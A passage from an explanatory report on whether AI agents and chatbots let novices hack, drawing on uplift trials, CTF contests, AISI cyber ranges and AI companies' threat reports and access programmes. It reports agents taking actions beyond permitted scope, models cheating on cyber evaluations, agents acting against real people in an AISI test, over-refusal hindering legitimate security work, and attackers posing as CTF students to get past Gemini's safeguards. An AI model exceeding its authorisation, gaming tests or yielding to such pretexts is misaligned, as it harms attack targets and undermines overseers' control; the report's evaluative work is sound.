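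Human direction seems to have mattered too. Yu and colleagues let the same agent work on the network alone, and it scored 76, above the average for either group. But it never got into an internal machine, which most people using it did. This was a single run, so the failure may have been bad luck. People most often stepped in to tell the agent what to do next.

Participants with AI agents took 505 actions outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by participants without AI. Four people took 87% of those 505 actions, but most of the others with agents also went out of scope at least once. Outside a practice network, a well-meaning student using an agent could break the law this way.

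### Where AI levels skill

The best evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from tasks that involve getting started or making sense of unfamiliar code. The less skilled participants gained more in Meta's test, in RAND's easiest chain and in the reverse-engineering experiment, though only the reverse-engineering result was statistically significant. Each result also has a different alternative explanation: practice in Meta's test, chance in RAND's, and a measure that rewards speed in the reverse-engineering experiment. It would be a coincidence if all three had pushed the results in the same direction, so AI probably does help novices more on such tasks.

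The main evidence that AI multiplies skill is the speed of the elite teams in Hack The Box's contest. The experiments don't support the claim. RAND's novices sped up more than its technical participants, and the expert reverse engineers showed no significant gain in their rate of understanding. But those studies used chatbots, while the contest teams used agents. Agents may well help experts more than novices, even though chatbots did not, because an expert can quickly tell whether an agent is on the right track. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign agents to some novices and some experts, and report each group's gains separately.

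In a complete attack, how much the user's skill matters depends on which steps the AI can do. In 2025, neither novices nor technical people could complete RAND's harder chains with chatbots, so their difference in skill hardly affected the outcome. Skill matters more when an agent can do most of the work but gets stuck, as one did in Yu and colleagues' network. Once an agent can do every step, a novice can get the same result as someone more skilled, and by April 2026 that was true of all of RAND's challenges.

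## What changes when the AI can do the exercise alone?

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only a little, to work around processes that had hung. Almost nobody in the human trial had finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot.

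A trial of chatbot users was a fair guide to what novices could achieve when chatbots were the best help available, but it now gives only a lower limit. Suppose nine novices in ten can install an agent and tell it to find the flag, and the agent succeeds every time. About 90% of novices would then finish a chain that hardly any would have finished with a chatbot, an uplift of nearly 90 percentage points. Those who finish may have learned nothing, and the other 10% would fail because they couldn't install the software, not because they lacked security knowledge.

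RAND did not measure that uplift. It ran no new randomised trial, and the people giving the instructions were researchers who knew the challenges had solutions. A novice might never get the agent installed, or might give up when it hangs. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users still find installing Claude Code daunting, but they expect this to change quickly, partly because a chatbot can guide them through the installation.

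Some evidence suggests that an agent's user still matters. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, an Anthropic study of Claude Code found that experts get much more out of it than novices, but only modestly more than intermediate users. But people mostly use Claude Code to build software, where they have to decide what they want and judge whether it works. In a CTF challenge they have to do neither, because the goal is the flag and the platform checks it. Novices would probably do nearly as well as RAND's researchers on the same challenges, and worse on anything less well defined.

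In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about real systems that have been only partly repaired after a break-in. It also slightly weakens the test, since a model that starts from another's progress hasn't shown that it could do the whole job itself.

### How agents rose through the contests

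A year earlier, agents did well in some contests and failed completely in others. In March 2025, Hack The Box held a contest for AI and human teams. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, while 12% of human teams solved all 20, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). The one challenge that every AI team failed was also the hardest for people.

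One of those AI teams was Claude, which Anthropic entered in seven contests that year. Five involved solving challenges:

| Contest in 2025 | Challenges Claude solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans (March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | None | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | None | Not given |
| Airbnb's invitational (June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

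Claude's contest rankings are a rough guide to its ability. More than a third of the picoCTF teams solved nothing, so Claude was in the top 3% of all teams but only the top 5% of those that solved something. In the Hack The Box contest, a researcher started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that it would otherwise have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

The Airbnb result shows the agent's limits more clearly. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. It was about as fast as the best people on the challenges it could do, but extra time barely helped with the rest. PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest contests and seem to have had no challenges easy enough for it, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

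Anthropic had also seen a small example of what RAND found a year later. During picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher described the challenges to it in a chat window, because relaying messages through a person held it back. It did far better when it could use a computer with standard security tools.

Help Net Security reported that although the best AI team finished behind the best human team at the NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, AI teams had their largest advantage on challenges of medium difficulty. One would expect this if people can do the easy challenges anyway and agents still fail many of the hard ones.

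Contests mostly can no longer show how an agent compares with people, as they could in 2025, because so many people now bring agents. The 2026 results look like another jump. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in a Hack The Box contest that only two had completed in 2024 and three in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The top 50 teams in picoCTF all got full marks. But these are results for teams of people with an unknown amount of AI help, and Hack The Box also changed its challenges and attracted different teams.

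### Longer attacks on practice networks

Government testers avoid that problem by running the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of short tasks at four levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels by who could typically solve the tasks. The lowest level is for technical people with little security experience, such as data analysts. Apprentice tasks need roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

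No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at such tasks. This Anthropic model was then available only to selected defenders. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

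Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. "The Last Ones" represents a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The other range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment. In the April test, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. It was one of the two models that had solved all of RAND's challenges, so those challenges were clearly not the hardest available.

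Mythos Preview at first failed "Cooling Tower", getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial part. Within weeks, AISI tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

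Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are too few by themselves to show that the newer version is better. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Which version is better matters less for judging danger, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and a failed attempt on a practice network costs only money.

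AISI also estimates how fast agents are improving. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow just under threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

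These estimates are uncertain because human experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks and guessed the times for the rest. But other groups get similar numbers. The research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, based on tests with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from the evaluation group METR imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software work in general. The exact rate is uncertain, but all three estimates are well under a year.

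Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind. In July 2026, AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. GLM-5.2 could therefore probably solve many of RAND's challenges too, though nobody has reported trying. On tasks both models solved every time, it cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's developer cannot withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it.

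The gap is wider for longer attacks. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, similarly found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed significantly below the best closed models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

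### Why evaluators are running out of exercises

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's short tasks are nearly saturated. Six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, which is partly why it keeps the limit.

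AI models can also solve public exercises. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from four CTF contests, was once a standard test of hacking ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model).

Saturated tests, on which models score near the maximum, can mislead people about which model is more dangerous. In spring 2026, some commentators concluded that GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives two reasons for the confusion. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used the stronger April version but were saturated, so they hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits (working attacks on particular flaws).

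A high score can also overstate a model's hacking skill, because the model may have cheated on some of the tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A real attacker, however, has no reason to care whether the agent took the intended route.

Evaluators have responded by making the tests harder and closer to real software. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. It scores models on how far they get towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 scored 78%, against 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. Those scores are still far enough apart to rank the models, but later models may not have much room to score higher.

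### What the newest models can do

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no CTF benchmark among its four main cyber tests. The four include ExploitBench and a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests, and calls the model's overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any it had released.

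Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a student can't tell from a Mythos score what help Fable will give. Anthropic generally uses Mythos to show what the underlying model can do. It kept both names for version 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and in the July system card it attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvement. Opus 5 performed better than Opus 4.8 overall, including at finding flaws, but worse than Mythos 5, and it was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. AISI also regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

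If that is right, companies can't avoid the problem by not training models to hack. A model good enough to find and fix the bugs in a large program will also be able to solve many security exercises. The ordinary coding assistants that students already use will probably keep getting better at CTFs, even if no company trains them for it.

OpenAI's newer models have raised a different concern, that someone in charge of an agent might not fully control it. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is about what the model does without being asked, so it is weak evidence of how much the model would help a novice.

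### Whether the safety thresholds name novices

AI companies publish frameworks defining which capabilities they consider dangerous enough to need extra protection. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The September system card places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2.

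The card gives no such pair of thresholds for hacking. It reports cyber tests in a separate chapter, outside the evaluations that the policy requires. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card has the same structure. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and it restricts their cyber abilities accordingly. But that statement doesn't specify whether the risk comes from novices, experts or both.

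OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. Under the April 2025 version, a model had High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. It had High capability in cybersecurity if it removed existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Google's 2025 framework also covered help with high-impact cyberattacks, whoever carried them out.

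Ee, Rosen and colleagues write in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that leading AI companies have begun to trigger their internal risk thresholds for cybersecurity.

There is a good argument for defining the danger by the attack instead of the attacker. Once an agent does all the work, the skill of the person who starts it hardly matters, so a threshold based on novices would add little. But a threshold that counts only attacks on well-protected targets can miss many easy attacks. Based on their results with models already on public sale, Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to break into many systems that lack security updates, if they can't already. Those break-ins wouldn't require a model that can defeat a well-protected company's security.

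### What a solved exercise leaves out

Even in AISI's ranges, the model starts with a foothold in the network and a defined goal. A real attacker must first choose a target worth attacking and find a way in. The organisers of an exercise choose the target and guarantee that a solution exists. Someone attacking a real company could spend weeks on a system with no useful flaw, and an agent with no experience of such attacks might not know when to stop.

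The other large omission is active defenders. AISI's ranges have none, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose an agent would complete a 32-step attack in 30% of attempts without defenders. Now add a 2% chance at each step that defenders notice and shut the agent out. The chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.98³², or about 52%, so the success rate falls to about 16%. With a 5% chance at each step, it falls to about 6%.

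(The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that being careful doesn't make the agent less likely to succeed. In practice, staying quiet usually means working more slowly and giving up some options.)

Detection also makes it harder to try again. On a practice network, the operator can restart a failed agent as often as the budget allows, but real defenders who catch the first attempt may repair the flaw before the second. An attacker who doesn't care which company he gets into can still move on to another. Across hundreds of poorly watched companies, even a 6% success rate would be alarming. Exercises therefore overstate the threat to a particular well-defended organisation much more than the threat to the weakest ones.

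AISI likewise concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access. It cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April, AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks, but its ranges still had neither in July.

Axios reported that Xbow, an autonomous penetration testing system, reached the top of HackerOne's global leaderboard in summer 2025. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their real systems. Xbow's ranking shows that an AI system can find flaws that nobody planted. But the companies had invited the search, so Xbow didn't have to avoid detection, and its high rank may come partly from submitting many reports.

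The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a whole intrusion. Seventeen got into the network. Four of those went on to gain full control of the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers, and one other completed the full sequence. *The Offensive Frontier*, the company's report, argues that a model capable of only part of an intrusion is already dangerous, because most defences still work at human speed. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about speed is fair. If an agent does in an hour what takes an expert a day, defenders have much less time to notice it.

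Claude has faced live opponents in contests only as a defender. In two of its seven contests in 2025, it had to protect a network from human attackers. It came 10th of 28 teams in the first, where the attackers went after it less hard than they went after the human teams, and 6th of 9 in the second. It couldn't log in to one server because the server played an animation of fish at every login, which a person could have stopped with one keystroke. That was an early-2025 model, and current ones may handle the animation easily, but ordinary company networks are full of oddities that nobody thinks to put in an exercise.

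AISI's *Incident Report* adds unplanned evidence from a July 2026 test in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. None of the serious attempts succeeded, and both the people targeted and AISI's own monitoring noticed something wrong. This suggests that the agents weren't good at staying hidden, but AISI warns that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance stopped them.

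Tests with no defender also leave out how AI helps defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. A company can run the same agents on its own systems and fix the flaws they find before an attacker gets there. Tests with active defenders are expensive to build, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are. If an agent beats a tired team of two on a night shift, that doesn't show that it could beat a bank's security team.

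## Do real attackers use AI to make up for missing skill?

Real attackers face live defenders, which most exercises leave out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sometimes catch attackers using their AI models, and they describe some of these cases in public threat reports. A few of the attackers seem to have lacked skills that their crimes would once have required. Others already knew how to attack systems and used AI to do more of it.

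### When AI writes the malware

One of the strongest claims that a criminal lacked skill is about someone who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal sold them on dark web forums for $400 to $1,200, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic concluded that the seller appeared to depend on AI to develop the ransomware. AI wrote the product, and any direct harm to victims would come from the buyers.

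The seller probably gained more from AI than the buyers did. Criminals were selling ready-made malware long before chatbots existed, so a buyer with $400 could presumably have bought it from a seller who knew how to program.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a more capable user, a Russian-speaking developer working on software to steal passwords and control other people's computers. Many of the developer's requests required deep knowledge of Windows. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the code it wrote also had legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer probably assembled that code into malware elsewhere, but it couldn't verify what happened outside its platform, so the harm is unknown. Here too, AI wrote code for the attacker, but the attacker had to know what to ask for and how to fit the pieces together.

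OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given this developer abilities beyond what public resources offer. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reached similar conclusions about two other groups. One of them, which OpenAI considered "technically competent but unsophisticated", mainly wanted to work faster and write more convincing messages in several languages.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much AI helps attackers partly because they asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether AI provided anything that attackers couldn't have found elsewhere. Anthropic asked whether this seller could have made the ransomware without it. Being able to make ransomware is new for someone who can't program, even if any competent programmer could write the same code. Anthropic's question therefore matters more to anyone worried about how many people can commit such crimes.

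Anthropic's bluntest statement about missing skill concerns job fraud rather than hacking. Security Boulevard quotes the company on people who "cannot otherwise write basic code" but now pass technical interviews at technology companies and keep the jobs. The employers' problem resembles the one contest organisers have with flags, because people passed a test of skill without having the skill.

### When AI carries out the attack

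In newer cases, AI often does much of the attack itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone, politically motivated French-speaking hacker who used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker had AI agents look for weaknesses and check one another's findings, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They also stole data on party donors and students' applications, some of them from minors. The attacker then built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. AI wrote software for the attacker and also took actions on their behalf.

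Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into the kind of threat usually associated with well-resourced groups. But the details don't establish that this attacker was low-level. The campaign used custom-built tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four victims' websites. An outside reader can't tell whether Claude supplied most of that skill or the attacker already had it and used Claude to save time.

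Another case in the same report involved people with relevant training. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Hunan province, targeted about fifty organisations. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates in a university's school of computing. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another.

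These two seem skilled enough to have passed a hacking course. Their AI agents searched for new flaws and collected information even when nobody was at the keyboard, so AI mostly gave them more working hours. Anthropic says a shortage of skilled operators used to limit such campaigns. A few trained people with agents can get around that shortage, but this doesn't show that untrained people could too.

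Anthropic's cases are stronger evidence that AI reduces the number of people an attack requires than that it makes up for missing skill, although Anthropic summarises the trend as "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One person doing the work of a team may be a novice relying on AI for expertise, or an expert who no longer needs colleagues. The most autonomous campaign Anthropic had reported by the end of 2025 came from a suspected state-sponsored group rather than a typical novice. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in that campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

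Some evidence suggests that AI agents can replace knowledge. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. It found that they often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to AI. One of them went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Still, they belonged to an experienced criminal network that knew which data was worth stealing and how to get money for it.

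People generally still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

AI also doesn't necessarily give attackers the caution that comes with experience. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Google's Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that this mistake helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign.

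### Why a case is not a measurement

The hacktivist broke into 14 of 42 targets with AI, but there is no control group to show how many the same person would have broken into without it. If the number is ten, AI added four break-ins, or about 10 percentage points. If it is zero, AI added all 14, or 33 points. The case is shocking either way, but we can't tell from it which figure is closer.

The uplift from any one company's model may be even smaller. Some attackers in OpenAI's cases used several companies' models, and Anthropic found attackers using publicly available frameworks that automate much of an attack. An attacker who lost access to Claude might have continued with another model or one of these frameworks.

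Companies can examine what people type into their own products, but generally not what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. They infer an attacker's skill from the conversations, in which a lazy expert can look a lot like a novice. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found.

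Careless attackers are also easier to catch. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an autonomous attack system, along with data stolen from victims, on a server its operator had left exposed. A more careful operator might have gone unnoticed. If investigators mostly find the careless ones, attackers who use AI will look less skilled than they are.

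Google warned that such systems could make attacks more accessible to criminals with little technical skill. The fear is reasonable, particularly for targets that haven't installed security updates, but it isn't a finding about the person who ran this server. Google also didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

AI's effect on attackers' speed is easier to document than its effect on their skill. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. But TeamPCP had been attacking widely used software sources since March 2026 and had developed its own malware. The theft therefore shows how quickly experienced criminals can now work, but it is weak evidence about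 what beginners can do with AI.

### What larger counts add

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders (560) used AI to help develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. AI therefore helped most of them prepare, whereas it ran or coordinated the operation in most of Anthropic's showcase cases from September. This difference may be partly due to timing, since the showcase cases extend to August 2026, but it is surely also because Anthropic picked the most striking cases.

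Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score also measures how concerning the misuse was, not how likely an attack was to succeed, so the increase doesn't mean that successful attacks rose by the same proportion.

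The most relevant result for novices is the weak link Guru and colleagues found between skill and risk. After they removed technical skill from the score, its correlation with skill was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the remaining score. They conclude that the attackers who got the most uplift from AI were not necessarily the more skilled ones.

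If AI were making up for missing skill, one would expect a weak link like this, but there are two other possible reasons for it. The first is that the skill ratings may be inaccurate. If half the variation in them were random error, the true correlation would be about 0.40 (0.28 divided by the square root of 0.5), which would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

The second is how the researchers chose accounts. They included only banned accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it. That probably excludes beginners who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up, but not those who got far enough to alarm someone. Leaving out the unsuccessful beginners makes beginners as a group look riskier, so skill seems to matter less. The data also contain no attackers working without AI, so they can't show whether skill mattered more before AI.

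Counts of software flaws wouldn't settle the question either. The number of flaws that attackers exploit can rise even when the share they exploit stays the same. If the number of flaws recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

Even a doubling in the count of exploited flaws wouldn't show that the number of attacks had doubled. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, and attackers have had less time to exploit the most recently recorded flaws. The count also doesn't identify the attackers, so it can't show whether more novices are attacking or the same experts are working faster. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers are still mostly going after known, unfixed problems,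 but with much greater speed and scale. That fits faster experts somewhat better, though novices with agents would probably start with known problems too.

### Attackers who claim to be students

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some state-linked attackers posed as students or CTF players when asking Gemini for help it would otherwise refuse, and that this sometimes worked. Google has since taken action against them and strengthened the model's safeguards, but the underlying problem remains because, as Google notes, the same questions would be harmless from a real CTF player.

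A user's stated purpose is weak evidence because a liar can state it as easily as an honest person. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot that they are working on a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, and ten of them are lying. Refusing everyone would block 9,990 legitimate requests to stop ten harmful ones, while believing everyone would help all ten attackers. Companies therefore need other evidence. OpenAI, for example, looks for patterns in an account's behavior over time, because many requests from attackers look innocent on their own.

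Checking that someone is a student would help less than it seems, because enrolment doesn't show what they will do with the answer. The two undergraduates in Hunan would have passed the check.

### Why a tutor might not appear in the reports

The attackers in these cases used general chatbots and coding agents, not tutors built for security training. This is mild evidence that tutors aren't attackers' first choice, but some attackers may still have learned from one.

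Using AI to learn hacking is much harder to trace than using it to write malware or run an attack, because threat reports start from suspicious activity and learning seldom looks suspicious. Someone could practise with an AI tutor in March and break into a company in September using other tools. The tutor's operator would have a record of ordinary homework questions, and the company's investigators would have evidence of the break-in, but neither would have a reason to connect them.

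Tutors also have few users compared with general chatbots. SENSAI had 2,742 in about a year. Even if someone had followed all of them for years and found no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as about one in 900, because with no cases among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is roughly 3 divided by n. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a group that size would have about a 76% chance of containing no cases.

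Some criminals seem to want AI to teach them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that sellers of illicit AI tools on underground forums advertise help with understanding cybersecurity concepts and expanding a buyer's skills. It also observed a suspected China-linked attacker using Gemini for help with kinds of systems the attacker didn't know well. This help resembles tutoring, though it came from a general chatbot.

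## What do AI companies let a learner ask?

SENSAI runs on an OpenAI model, so a student's question has to comply with OpenAI's rules as well as the university's. OpenAI requires users of its security programme to accept a policy that forbids dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A student attacking a practice machine has authorisation, so this policy permits the work. However, the safeguards that control what the model will answer may still block the request.

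OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered legitimate security work. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with verified-access programmes, which relax some safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. They designed these programmes for security professionals, and it isn't obvious where a learner fits.

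### What everyone can ask

Anthropic and OpenAI sort security requests in much the same way. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed tasks open to every user, including reviewing code for security, working out how someone might attack a system, fixing known flaws and finding flaws in one's own source code. OpenAI's list for users without special approval is similar. The companies may block other work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works, unless they have verified the user.

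Some activity is off limits even to verified users. Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which stop a system from working for its users), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. In February, OpenAI's list of prohibited activities included stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

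Neither company lists explaining a concept as a separate use, but most explanations should be allowed. A reviewer has to understand a flaw to find it in code, so a model that helps reviewers has to explain flaws. Requests for a complete working attack are more likely to fail. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-6 Astra released to the public in September reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. These are working attacks that demonstrate a flaw, and many CTF challenges require one as the solution.

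Google also gave vetted defenders first access to a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). That doesn't show which questions Gemini will answer for an ordinary student. But Google has reason to be wary of people who say they are playing a CTF, because its own researchers caught attackers using that story.

The rules for the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes don't mention students, courses or CTFs, so they neither protect nor ban exercises specifically. Universities can apply to Anthropic's programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) discusses CTFs as a test of the company's models, whose score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. An AI company may therefore see a student's homework as the kind of task it uses to measure how dangerous its models are.

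### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. On 2 December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set these terms:

| Tier | Examples of work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
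| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals can get only Defense Access, but penetration testing and exploit development require at least the next tier. Someone learning penetration testing on their own therefore can't get approval for it, even if they prove their identity.

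Anthropic describes the evidence it wants from in-house teams, testing firms and government teams that apply for Red Team Access, but gives no description for courses, training companies or contest organisers. Fitting a description doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic doesn't say it will refuse everyone else, but a course would have to apply without knowing what evidence to send.

Some of that evidence is hard for a learner to provide. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and an in-house team can use such certificates to show its experience. Anthropic names the OSCP as one of these certificates, and OffSec's PEN-200 course prepares people to earn it. Students taking the course have to study with the ordinary safeguards on, because they don't yet have the certificate that helps professionals get fewer refusals.

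Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked while it refines the safeguards. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. A student with an assignment due in a few days might get a decision on Defense Access in time, but probably not on Red Team Access.

### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

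OpenAI has changed its programme more often. It started a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 and planned in April to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June it launched Daybreak, a larger set of security products that included Trusted Access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

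On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, for work such as testing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responded to a set of advanced requests, on subjects including exploit development and getting around a login:

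| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

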